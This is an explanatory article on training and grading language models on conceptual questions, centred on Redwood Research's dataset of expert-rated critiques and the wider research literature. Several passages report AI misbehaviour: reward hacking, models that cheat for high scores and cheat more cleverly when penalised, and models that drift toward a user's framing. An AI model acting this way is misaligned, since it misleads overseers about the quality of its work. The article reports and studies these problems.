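# Training AI models to reason about questions whose answers cannot be checked

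## Questions that argument can address but no test can settle

Artificial intelligence researchers use "conceptual reasoning" to mean reasoning about questions that arguments can help with but that nobody can settle by looking up an answer, running an experiment or writing a proof. Whether people have free will is one such question, and many others come up in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. These questions are a problem for companies that build language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), because some of the most productive training methods of recent years depend on automatically checking whether an answer is right. Since 2025 a small team now at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has worked on training and testing models where no such check exists, often with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.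 Much of the direct evidence on the subject comes from that team.

### What makes a question conceptual

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the LMCA dataset, roughly defines a conceptual question as one that people can make progress on by considering and debating arguments, even though they have no realistic access to the ground truth (a known correct answer to check answers against) and no widely accepted method for resolving the question.

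Free will is a clear example. Even if neuroscientists measured everything that happens in a brain before a decision, two philosophers could accept every measurement and still disagree about whether the decision was free, because they disagree about what freedom requires. Another example is utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. No observation would show that it is the best moral theory, and moral philosophers have no procedure they would all accept for deciding whether it is.

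The requirement that arguments help is easier to overlook, but without it the definition would include questions on which no one can make progress. The debate over what knowledge is shows the kind of progress argument can make. Many philosophers once took knowledge to be justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier gave two short counterexamples in which people's beliefs were justified and true, but true only by luck. Most readers agreed that these beliefs were not knowledge, so the definition failed, though philosophers still have not agreed on a replacement.

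*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), a study independent of the Redwood team, tested how far this sort of progress goes when language models do the arguing. One copy of a model produced counterexamples to a definition and another copy repaired it, in a cycle that ran thousands of times in all across 20 concepts. Human experts rejected many of the counterexamples, and a language model acting as judge accepted roughly twice as many as the humans did. Even so, the humans agreed moderately well with one another, and with the model, about which counterexamples worked. This gives some support to the idea that people can recognise a good argument on a question that stays open. In the longer runs, however, the definitions grew wordier without becoming more accurate, and some concepts never reached a stable definition.

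A question can be unanswered without being conceptual. Scientists may not yet know whether a particular chemical causes cancer, but they broadly agree on what kinds of study would answer the question. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues listed the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had then been open for more than 160 years, as a standard example of a question that is not conceptual. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved it. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Mathematicians had agreed all along on what would settle the hypothesis, while philosophers have no such agreement about free will.

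Designing a voting rule raises both kinds of question. Proof can settle whether a list of requirements for the rule is self-contradictory. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining voters' rankings into one collective ranking can meet these three requirements for every possible set of rankings: rank A above B whenever every voter does, let the collective order of A and B depend only on how voters order those two, and avoid making one voter a dictator. Designers must still decide which requirement to give up. They must also decide whether a formal condition captures what people mean by a fair election, which Cooper and colleagues see as a conceptual question. A model that helped with the design would need to handle both the mathematical and the conceptual parts, but a trainer could automatically check only the mathematical part.

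Forecasts of the distant future are a less obvious case, because a correct answer will exist one day, but not in time to help anyone judge the forecast now. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, which announced the first version of the dataset, counts such forecasts as conceptual, along with many questions in AI safety. The team's later *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the category more loosely, as questions where empirical evidence is limited, no practically verifiable answer exists and people must rely heavily on argument. Under that description, a question can qualify even if some evidence bears on it, so the category is larger and its boundary less clear.

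### Three ways of evaluating research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith arrives at nearly the same category by asking which parts of alignment research people could safely hand over to AI. (Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend.) He argues that the answer depends on how well people can evaluate the results, so he sorts research by the method of evaluation.

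Carlsmith calls a domain "number-go-up" when a single number is enough to judge the work. His standard example is a language model's error in predicting internet text. Much research on making AI more capable is like this, and so is some alignment research, such as attempts to reduce how often a model cheats on its tasks.

Most of biology and physics is what Carlsmith calls normal science. Here evaluators ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well conducted, whether an interpretation fits the rest of the data, and what it predicts. They still have a good record of agreeing, which Carlsmith credits to constant contact with experiment and to formal methods such as proof (he counts mathematics as normal science). Evaluation is harder in fields with less of either, such as neuroscience, where researchers have limited experimental access to the brain, and economics, where they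 often cannot run controlled experiments. A good deal of alignment research is also normal science. One of his examples is the finding by Betley and colleagues that language models became notably misaligned after further training on insecure code, which other researchers can try to reproduce and probe.

That leaves conceptual research, which people evaluate mainly by thinking and arguing about it. Philosophy, futurism and some political debate belong here. Work falls into this category because of how people have to evaluate it, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. His alignment examples include early arguments that advanced AI might be dangerous at all, and safety cases, which are structured arguments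 that a system is safe enough to use. Work can also leave the category. For example, as models have grown more capable, researchers have begun to run experiments on ideas about deceptive AI that were once purely theoretical.

Carlsmith thinks humanity has a weak record of evaluating conceptual research, citing disagreements that have persisted for generations. He is less sure that AI will find such research harder to do. He already considers leading models decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates, and he points out that feedback on an argument doesn't require a slow physical experiment. His category overlaps almost completely with the Redwood team's, but Cooper and colleagues include progress through argument in their definition. Carlsmith defines conceptual research only by the checks that evaluators lack, and claims only that human thought provides some signal.

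Researchers want models to be good at this because much of the work on reducing AI risks has no quick experimental feedback. Someone has to decide which dangers to prepare for and whether a safety case holds, and if the answer is badly wrong there may be no second attempt. In the 2026 post, Cooper and colleagues also argue that once models do such work as well as human experts, they could produce far more of it than people do unaided, so a great deal may depend on whether that happens before AI acquires its more dangerous abilities. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) opposes speeding up this progress, on the grounds that weakness at conceptual reasoning is a large part of what keeps current models safe.

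### What each stage of training needs

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next. Developers train it by adjusting the parameters, usually in several stages, though companies order and mix the stages differently. Each stage needs a signal for which outputs to favour, and conceptual questions provide less of that signal as training goes on.

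Pretraining comes first. The model predicts each next word across trillions of words of text, and its penalty depends on the probability *p* that it gave to the word the author actually wrote. This penalty, called cross-entropy loss, is −ln *p*, which is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for 0.01. Adjusting the parameters to reduce the average penalty teaches the model grammar, facts and many patterns of argument.

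Writing about free will is as useful for pretraining as any other text, since the next word is always known. But that word is only what somebody wrote. Muddled and brilliant essays both count toward the average loss, and nothing labels them as good or bad. Pretraining data presumably contains both high-quality and low-quality conceptual reasoning, as Cooper and colleagues remark, so a pretrained model may well be able to argue carefully but need some elicitation to do so.

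In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example requests with good responses, often written by people, and train the model to predict those responses in the same word-by-word way. The trained model answers questions, whereas the pretrained model would only have continued the text. Experts can write such responses for conceptual questions, but developers cannot check them before training, as they can with solutions to mathematics problems. For an essay on the best moral theory, they have only the opinion of whoever reads it, and few readers have the right expertise. Carlsmith notes that alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work and few people able to give feedback on it, and that those people disagree about which existing work is good. Imitation has a further weakness on open questions, because training penalises any departure from the words of the demonstration,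 even when the model's argument is equally good.

The next stage replaces demonstrations with comparisons. People read two responses to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to score responses in a way that predicts these choices. In the usual formula, if two responses have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*)), so equal scores give 50% and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The language model then produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely, a process called reinforcement learning. Paul Christiano helped invent this method of learning from human preferences and develop it into what the host of his 2026 lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, calls a key technique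 behind ChatGPT.

This is the first stage at which a conceptual question can give a signal that separates better answers from worse ones, because raters can compare two essays on free will without knowing whether anyone has it. But their ratings record which essay they liked, which may not be the better one. Cooper and colleagues worry that training a model hard to please its users may worsen its judgement, and that safety training could make a model worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, as philosophers constantly need to do. The forum post *a conflict between ai alignment and philosophical competence* goes further, conjecturing without experimental evidence that training an AI to serve human values could distort its views on what morality is. Generally stronger models ranked higher when Cooper and colleagues compared how well models judged arguments. This is mildly reassuring, but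 it cannot show whether those models would have judged better still with less training to please.

Much of AI models' recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program scores each attempt by comparing its final answer with the known one or by running its code against a set of tests. In a simple version, training makes each attempt more or less likely depending on how its reward differs from the average. If 3 attempts out of 10 are correct and each correct one earns a reward of 1, the average is 0.3, so each correct attempt gets a push of +0.7 and each wrong one a push of −0.3. Over many problems, the model comes to favour whatever methods tend to produce right answers. David Bau, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Northeastern University, describes this in an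 interview with Yascha Mounk, *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, as strengthening a network's connections when it gets something right and weakening them when it gets something wrong, billions of times over.

This procedure fails on the question of free will because no program can tell which of ten essays is correct. All ten get the same reward, so the updates are zero and the model learns nothing. Trainers can automate a few partial checks. For example, a program can detect a mistake when a model rates "A and B" as more probable than A alone, without knowing whether A is true. But a model can pass every check of this kind and still give absurd answers, as long as they are consistent with each other.

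Cooper and colleagues published some evidence in 2025 on whether reasoning habits learned on checkable problems carry over to questions that cannot be checked. They compared ten pairs of models that differed mainly in whether the model wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering, a skill that companies develop largely with verifiable rewards. Each model rated written criticisms of philosophical and other arguments. The team measured how often the model ranked two criticisms in the opposite order from a human expert, counting clearer mistakes more heavily. Random guessing scored 0.173 and the best model 0.080, where lower is better. The extra reasoning reduced the error in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one. Every gap was smaller than 0.02, which is about the statistical margin on each score. The team still believes that longer reasoning can help, because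 models made some of their mistakes after very little reasoning, and a few worked examples in the prompt got them to reason more thoroughly. Its best guess is that training on mathematics and code does not generalise to conceptual questions.

Other evidence is mixed. The evaluation organisation METR, cited by the team, found in early 2026 that AI agents were exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to verify, but had significantly worse judgement than human experts. Yet scores on the team's own conceptual tests have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, so some of the general improvement in models does carry over to conceptual reasoning, even if long reasoning was not the cause in 2025.

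The remaining option is to have an expert, or a model that imitates one, score each essay, and to use that score as the reward. The ten essays would then get different scores, so the model could learn from them, but it would also be rewarded for whatever impresses the judge. Christiano warns that current training already produces models that pursue high scores and sometimes cheat to get them, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Programmers can repair a faulty unit test once they spot the trick, but a trick in an essay on free will may be hard to spot.

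## Why trainers grade arguments rather than conclusions

If experts scored a model's answers and those scores served as the reward, training would mostly pass on the experts' opinions. An expert who believes in free will, for example, would reward essays that defend it. When Cooper and colleagues built LMCA, their dataset of rated arguments, they instead had experts rate critiques. Each item pairs a position, meaning a text that states or argues for a claim, with a critique that tries to refute it.

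Advocates of grading arguments rather than conclusions make four claims. The central one is that people can evaluate arguments on philosophical issues with less controversy and subjectivity than they can evaluate "bottom-line" conclusions. The second is that evaluation is easier still when the argument comes with the existing arguments, claims and theories around it. The third is that rating an argument on one quality, such as how central it is to the issue, is sometimes easier than forming a single overall impression. The fourth is that evaluating arguments helps people make progress on the conclusions. Trainers need this last claim as much as the others, because if it is false, a model could become an excellent critic without giving better answers.

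Cooper and colleagues admit that they find the claims about evaluation hard to justify in theory, so they appeal to the history of philosophy. Few of its big debates have ended, but the two sides often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments.

### Two objections to utilitarianism

In the worked example, Alice proposes utilitarianism as a moral theory, and Bob could respond with the trolley problem. Many people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one, but wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop the same trolley. Both actions kill one person and save five, so something besides consequences seems to matter.

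Bob could also raise the problem of infinite utilities. If the universe contains infinitely many happy people, the total well-being that utilitarians want to maximise is infinite whatever anyone does. Rescuing a drowning child adds a finite amount, and ∞ + 1 is still ∞, so under utilitarianism the rescue is no better than walking past.

Both replies are sensible if Alice has not already dealt with them, and a grader can see this without knowing whether utilitarianism is true. The trolley objection is more central because it challenges the idea that only consequences matter, but it always depends on intuitions that Alice may not share. The infinity objection is less central, but Bob can easily state it in a form that is hard to dispute.

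If Alice had limited her theory to finite cases, the infinity objection would be as true as before but nearly irrelevant. If she had admitted that her theory gives a counterintuitive verdict about the bridge, and explained why she accepts it, Bob would tell her nothing new by merely describing the bridge, and he would have to answer her explanation.

LMCA's raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on centrality and on strength (how far it refutes what it attacks), and the product of the two scores measures the damage to the position. Suppose the trolley objection scores 0.9 for centrality and 0.5 for strength, a product of 0.45, and the infinity objection scores 0.3 and 0.9, a product of 0.27. If Alice limits herself to finite cases, the infinity objection's centrality might drop to 0.02 and its product to about 0.02, while the trolley objection stays at 0.45. If she instead defends her view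 of the bridge, the trolley objection's strength might drop to 0.1 and its product to 0.09. A rater can make these adjustments without having a view on which moral theory is best.

### Grading the verdict or the logic

One way to avoid using expert raters is to treat the majority view among experts as the answer key. A program could then score essays as it scores solutions to mathematics problems. But if most philosophers think free will is compatible with a universe governed by strict causal laws, a muddled essay for that view earns as much as a careful one, and the best essay against it earns nothing. The model learns which answer is popular. Cooper and colleagues exclude appeals to majority opinion from their own ratings, giving zero for strength to a critique whose only point is that most philosophers reject dualism, the view that the mind is not physical.

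Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* that a model's verdict on a moral dilemma reflects both its values and its reasoning, without separating the two. A model may share most people's priorities but be unable to apply a principle to a particular case. Bare verdicts also give a judge very little to assess. In tests for *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), which studied questions without a consensus answer, language models acting as judges gave very low scores to one-word stances such as "agree".

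The other option keeps the automatic check but applies it to the argument's logic. In *Argunauts Training Phase III*, Betz (2025) used such checks to train a small open model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, to analyse arguments. In the most formal of the basic tasks, the model reads a text, rewrites its argument as numbered premises and a conclusion, and translates each statement into a logical formula. Software then checks that the formulas are well formed, that the conclusion follows from the premises, and that no premise is logically irrelevant. Betz wrote about 40 such checks for 14 related tasks. Each check returns right or wrong, with a specific error message that the training also uses.

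These checks are precise and do not depend on taste. They can also expose hidden assumptions. One of Betz's sample texts argues that organised money is gaining power over American elections, because Super PACs (groups that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns) are reshaping the system and greatly increasing their donors' power. These reasons do not logically entail the conclusion, so the sample solution adds the premise that if such organisations are reshaping elections and increasing donors' power, then the power of organised money is growing. The argument then passes the checks. But anyone who doubted the original argument will doubt the new premise, and logic cannot settle whether that doubt is justified.

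An argument in LMCA shows how much a validity check can miss. Philosophers often hold that nobody can derive a claim about what ought to be from purely factual premises, and the argument is offered as a counterexample: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The reasoning is valid and uses both premises, so it would pass. One critique's objection is that the second premise only looks factual, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three experts gave this critique 0.95 or 1 overall. The same experts gave almost nothing to another critique, which locates the hidden "ought" in the first premise, even though that premise only reports what she believes.

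Betz's model also never learned some of the harder combined tasks, though it did learn informal and formal reconstruction, neither of which it could do at first. Betz warns that rewards which software can verify raise the risk of reward hacking, where a model earns more reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. The model's better test results did not carry over to conversation. When Betz showed it an essay claiming that school uniforms deter crime, full of crime statistics, it replied that the text contained no argument with clear premises and a conclusion. When Betz pressed it for a reconstruction, it left out the statistics and rested the conclusion on teachers' opinions about bullying and pupils' sense of belonging.

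Software also cannot tell whether a reconstruction is faithful to the original text. The system in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) uses a logic solver to check validity, but one language model translates the arguments into logic and another judges faithfulness. Kierans and colleagues had models recover the premises or conclusions of arguments from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, and a language model compared the answers with a reference list. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 out of 1. Much of the shortfall came from the format, as Claude Opus 4.5's score on questions about premises rose from 0.51 to 0.66 once the prompt stated how many premises to give. The grading model also agreed only moderately with a human grader. So trainers who grade reconstructions still need someone to judge what the author meant, and that judgement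 doesn't tell them whether the author was right.

### Do people agree about arguments?

One result in the LMCA paper closely fits its central claim. While discussing a shared set of critiques, raters came to agree closely on how strong one critique was, although they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. Most other large disagreements also shrank with discussion. However, Cooper and colleagues give no figure for how well the same people agreed about the conclusions. They show that people can agree about arguments, but the comparison with conclusions rests on philosophy's record and the raters' own impressions.

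Independent evidence that raters agree is weaker. In a counterexample study by Drucker and Mahowald, the two of them and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 of the models' attempts. Agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All five accepted a stressed professional poker player as a counterexample to "a game is an activity done for fun". They split over a mother who tells her child "You left the milk out again", which a model had offered against the definition of accusing as saying that someone did something wrong. The definitions were short and had almost no context, and the raters did not discuss their verdicts, so Cooper and colleagues would expect less agreement here than in their own data.

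Some critiques are harder to grade because they only state a conclusion. If a position depends entirely on the claim that God exists, and a critique denies that claim, the rater has to decide whether God exists, or at least how likely it is. LMCA contains cases like this, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that scoring them requires settling the disputed question.

Intuitions cause similar trouble. One position in the dataset is that poverty does not reduce people's freedom, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique is that a person born without legs and a person whose government removes their legs at birth live under the same constraint, so it is odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Four raters gave this critique overall scores from 0.35 to 0.78, and discussion did not resolve their disagreement. How convincing people find such an example often depends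 on what they already believe about freedom.

Cooper and colleagues reply that they tried to consider what other people would find intuitive, though their own intuitions still influenced the scores. They found that this caused much less disagreement than differences over what a text meant. But four of the six raters wrote the paper, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. Raters who share an outlook could agree about arguments partly because they already agree about conclusions.

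The evidence that context helps is indirect. In one case, the position is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. The critique objects that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about whether anyone proposing such a policy would already have taken that objection into account. In another case, the critique relies on the view that an act can be wrong only if it is bad for some particular person. That view appeals to many people but has well-known difficulties, and the raters disagreed about how much those difficulties should count against the critique.

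Cooper and colleagues think these disputes support their claim about context, because a fuller position text would have shown what the author had already considered. That is plausible, but nobody rated the same critique with and without the added material. Fuller context also gives more influence to whoever writes it. For example, if Alice mentions the bridge but offers a weak defence, raters may mark down an objection that she has not really answered.

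Scoring a critique's centrality and strength separately has had the most mixed results. For example, a critique might say that a voting system lacks an extremely important property when the property is unimportant. One rater might call the critique central but weak, because it doesn't show that anything important is missing. Another might call it strong but peripheral, because it does show that the property is missing. Such cases were so common that Cooper and colleagues stopped trying to resolve disagreements about either score and compared only the product, which comes out about the same either way. They kept the two scores because writing them down helped raters think and understand one another.

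### Do better arguments lead to better conclusions?

Cooper and colleagues support the last claim, that evaluating arguments helps with conclusions, by pointing out that people typically reach philosophical conclusions by constructing and considering arguments. That is true, but it does not show that the method works. Their own observation about philosophy counts against the claim, because if both sides have agreed for generations on which arguments matter and the debates are still open, agreeing about arguments has not been enough to settle them.

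A scientist who spots a correct idea early can keep collecting evidence until the doubters give in, as happened with plate tectonics. Philosophy lacks this remedy. A bad philosophical idea can survive any amount of discussion, and its defenders can rise to senior posts and hire people who agree with them. Ratings from such a field may be consistent and still reward the wrong things. Still, Gettier's counterexamples led most philosophers to drop a definition of knowledge, and Drucker and Mahowald cite work on causation as a case where philosophers' analyses improved over a long period. Argument seems to be better at ruling answers out than at choosing among those that remain.

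A language model's stated opinions can also depend on which arguments are in the prompt. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, asked five models 30 divisive historical, political and religious questions, with and without a few one-sentence arguments for one side. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b agreed with that side on 3% of the questions without the arguments, 40% when the prompt gave them as a paragraph, and 57% when it presented them as a conversation in which the model had already accepted each one. Across all the settings, most opinions did not move to the favoured side, and models almost always stayed neutral when asked to confirm the view with a yes or no.

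Cisneros-Velarde then replaced the arguments with ones about other questions. The 53-point gain in the conversation format shrank by 50 points, which suggests that the models were responding to the content of the arguments rather than showing a general tendency to agree. But when asked directly whether they agreed, two of the smaller models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B, agreed just as often after arguments about a different question from the same broad class.

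The last claim requires some sensitivity to content, since arguments that never changed a conclusion would not help anyone reach one. But these models were given arguments for only one side, and the experiment cannot show whether their new opinions were any better. A judge could rate every argument accurately and still reach a bad conclusion because nobody supplied the arguments on the other side. LMCA's critiques do oppose the position they come with, but raters score each critique separately, so the ratings include no information about how to combine several of them.

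Cooper and colleagues assume that arguments help people decide. They note that research on debate, where two models argue opposing sides before a judge, makes the same assumption. Researchers can test it on questions with known answers. For philosophy, Cooper and colleagues say it is less clear what the alternative to this assumption would be, apart from not using AI at all.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, tests the last claim more directly. It starts from the premise that a model which argues better will judge better. The researchers had a small model, Gemma-4 4B, write eight answers to each of several hundred prompts built from moral dilemmas in classic novels. The same model then compared the answers in pairs for the quality of their arguments, and its preferences became the reward. The model was a reasonable judge. When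 it had a stable preference between two human-written arguments, it chose the one people had rated higher 78.5% of the time.

Training made the model more decisive. Reversing the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas changed its verdict in 14.3% of cases before training and 6.6% afterwards. Its moral judgement did not improve. It sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0% of the time, down from 45.3%), and it accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often. Its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable, the only test with clear right answers, fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

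The result comes from one small model and may be partly due to the model grading itself. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did not train against a fixed outside judge, and no human evaluated the trained model's arguments. A reward based on careful expert ratings might work better.

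## Collecting expert ratings of arguments

Cooper and colleagues looked for arguments that were worth having experts rate for LMCA. They took 168 of the positions from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. Another 41 came from volunteers' philosophy coursework and 28 from earlier datasets. The team wrote 27 itself, and language models were the main authors of another 68. The topics include ethics, the philosophy of mind, politics, AI safety and decision theory, which studies what makes a choice rational.

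Models also wrote about half of the critiques, 478 of the 951 in the original paper. The team had models write a large number, asked the best model judges available to rate them all, and picked out critiques on which the judges disagreed. If two judges give the same critique very different scores, at least one must be far from a careful expert's rating, so the team could find hard cases without reading every critique. The team also added some critiques that the judges had rated highly, rightly or wrongly, and made the final selection by hand, looking for variety and interest. LMCA is therefore not a representative sample of the arguments people meet in ordinary life. It also puts models at a slight disadvantage in comparisons with people, since some critiques were included because a strong model misjudged them.

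Experts then rated every critique by hand, without seeing its source except in some early ratings, before the team realised that this might sway the scores. Each rating took about 5 to 15 minutes when the position and critique were short, and *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* mentions ratings that took more than 30 minutes. Even at ten minutes each, the 1,458 ratings in the paper would take about 240 hours, or six working weeks.

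Emery Cooper, the paper's first author, rated 946 of the 951 critiques. Caspar Oesterheld rated 211, Alexander Kastner 130, Chi Nguyen 103, Lukas Gloor 43 and Lukas Finnveden 25. When two raters' scores differed widely, they discussed the critique. A rater who had overlooked something could add a new rating with an explanation, and the old rating stayed in the dataset. Cooper also rechecked her scores that differed most from those of the strongest model judges.

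The paper is dated September 2025, but the team did not post it to a public preprint server until July 2026. The dataset has grown a good deal since the paper was written. By August 2026, it contained 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Emery Cooper had rated all but 16 of the critiques, and Oesterheld had rated those. The number of ratings per critique has stayed at about one and a half, so the team has spent most of its extra effort on adding new material rather than on getting second ratings. The dataset is not public, as the research group Epoch AI notes, and researchers have to ask Redwood Research for access.

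### Seven scores for each critique

Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1. The last column of this table gives the weight of each score in the rating loss, the team's measure of how much two raters disagree.

| Score | What the rater judges | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the attacked claims were false | 0.2, multiplied by strength |
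| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0.2, multiplied by centrality |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true | 0.1 |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what the critique means | 0.1 |
| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the argument | 0.05 |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one point | 0.05 |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered | 0.5 |

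Some of these ratings are easy to confuse. A critique can be correct but useless because its claims are beside the point, and it can refute a position despite an error in a side remark. Clarity measures precision, so a dense proof that takes an hour to follow can still score 1. Cooper and colleagues included clarity partly because of a known problem in research on debate, where a debater can hide a mistake in an argument so tangled that nobody can find it. A typical example of dead weight is a complaint that the position ignores the "nuanced complexities" of an issue, without saying what they are. A bad argument does not count as dead weight, because it is at least an attempt to refute something. The single issue rating describes a critique more than it measures its quality.

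Raters calculate the overall score by multiplying centrality by strength, then adjusting for insight, clarity and errors. Good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6. A perfect refutation surrounded by waffle and mistakes might get only 0.5.

A critique has a centrality of 0.4 if completely refuting the claims it attacks should reduce a reader's confidence in the position by 40%. In one example from the rubric, the position is that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either one would be enough to establish Z. Z fails only if both X and Y are false, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the probability of Z is 75%. If a critic refutes X, the probability of Z drops to 50%. That is a loss of 25 points out of 75, so attacking X has a centrality of 1/3. If Y had been presented as certain and X only as a minor hedge, the centrality of attacking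 X would be close to 0.

Suppose one critic refutes X and doesn't mention Y. This critique scores 1/3 for centrality and 1 for strength. A second critic also refutes X, but adds a hopeless attack on Y. The second critique attacks everything that supports Z, so its centrality is 1, but it refutes only a third of that support, so its strength is 1/3. The product is 1/3 both times, as it should be, because both critics weaken the position equally. The failed attack on Y lowers the second critique's correctness instead.

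The product should also stay about the same when two raters divide the credit differently between centrality and strength, which is why the team compares raters on the product alone. One position in LMCA is that approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, is good because it lets them vote honestly without thinking strategically. A critique gives the example of a voter who likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If she is sure that C will lose, she should vote for A alone, so she has to think strategically after all. Emery Cooper gave this critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while Finnveden gave it 0.34 and 0.94. Although the separate scores differ a lot, the products are 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave an overall score of 0.35.

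The rubric also contains rules for interpreting positions, and other experts might have chosen different ones. Raters take positions fairly literally. If a position says only that one voting system resists tactical voting better than another, a critique saying that the first system elects more extremists gets 0 for centrality, because the position never called that system better overall. When a position is ambiguous, raters mostly judge the critique against whichever plausible reading is worst for the critique, so one that refutes only one of two equally plausible readings scores very low. This is strict, but it stops vague objections from earning credit under the most convenient interpretation.

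### Measuring the gap between two raters

To compare two sets of scores for the same critique, Cooper and colleagues take the absolute difference on each item and add the differences up with the weights in the table:

rating loss = 0.5 × overall gap + 0.2 × gap in (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity gap + 0.1 × correctness gap + 0.05 × dead weight gap + 0.05 × single issue gap

The loss is 0 if the two agree on everything and 1 if they are as far apart as possible. If the human rater gives the critique less than 0.5 for clarity, the loss is instead half the overall gap plus half the clarity gap, because someone who can't tell what a critique means can't reliably score its other qualities.

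The weaker of the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument shows how the formula works. According to the critique, the hidden "ought" is in the first premise, but that premise only reports what she believes. Emery Cooper rated the critique 1 for centrality, because it attacks the whole point of the position, but 0 for strength, correctness and overall quality.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was taken in. It reasoned that the premise smuggles in moral content through the belief, called this a well-known fallacy, and gave the critique 0.9 for strength, 1 for correctness and 0.9 overall. On the other four scores it matched Emery Cooper exactly. The loss is therefore

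0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73.

By contrast, Nguyen's ratings differed from Emery Cooper's only in strength (0.1) and overall score (0.05), so the loss between them is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.045. For Oesterheld, who differed from Cooper only in giving 0.2 for correctness, the loss is 0.02. Opus 4's average loss over the whole dataset was 0.242, so this was one of its largest mistakes, though Cooper and colleagues describe it as a fairly typical kind of mistake.

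Oesterheld's 0.2 may be the best of the three human scores for correctness. Under the rubric, a 0 means that every statement in the critique is wrong, but this critique also correctly says that the argument is logically valid. Small inconsistencies like this are probably unavoidable when people estimate proportions by eye, and they limit how low anyone's loss can go.

More seriously, the formula rewards a rater for knowing roughly how good the average critique is. The average overall score in LMCA is a little over 0.3, so a model that understood nothing would do better by giving every critique 0.3 than by giving every critique 0.6. On a related measure, the mean squared error of the overall scores, only a few leading models did better than always answering with the dataset's average. So the team also uses the ranking error, which depends only on the order of a judge's scores.

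### How closely the raters agreed

The team tested how well raters agreed on a random subset of 52 critiques of 19 positions, since any two raters can agree on one critique by luck. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner rated all 52, Gloor rated the first 43 and Finnveden the first 23, all without seeing each other's scores. The raters then discussed the critiques and revised their scores, spending 7 to 8 hours in two meetings and some more time in writing. They were told to change a score only because of something about the argument, not just because the others disagreed.

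The team compared each person's ratings with the average of everybody's final ratings. It did the same for GPT-5, the best model it tested in 2025.

| Rating loss against the final average | All 52 critiques | Critiques that all six people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Individual raters, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.064 to 0.149 |
| Individual raters, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.044 to 0.065 |
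| GPT-5 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

On the full set, every rater's first ratings were closer to the final average than GPT-5's were. This comparison favors the humans, because the final average consists of their own revised scores and GPT-5 had no part in the discussion. On the smaller set, the rater furthest from the average was about as far from it as GPT-5 was (0.149 against 0.153). GPT-5 also had a higher ranking error, 0.068 against 0.007 to 0.024 for the humans' first ratings, but the margin of error on its score was about as large as the score itself.

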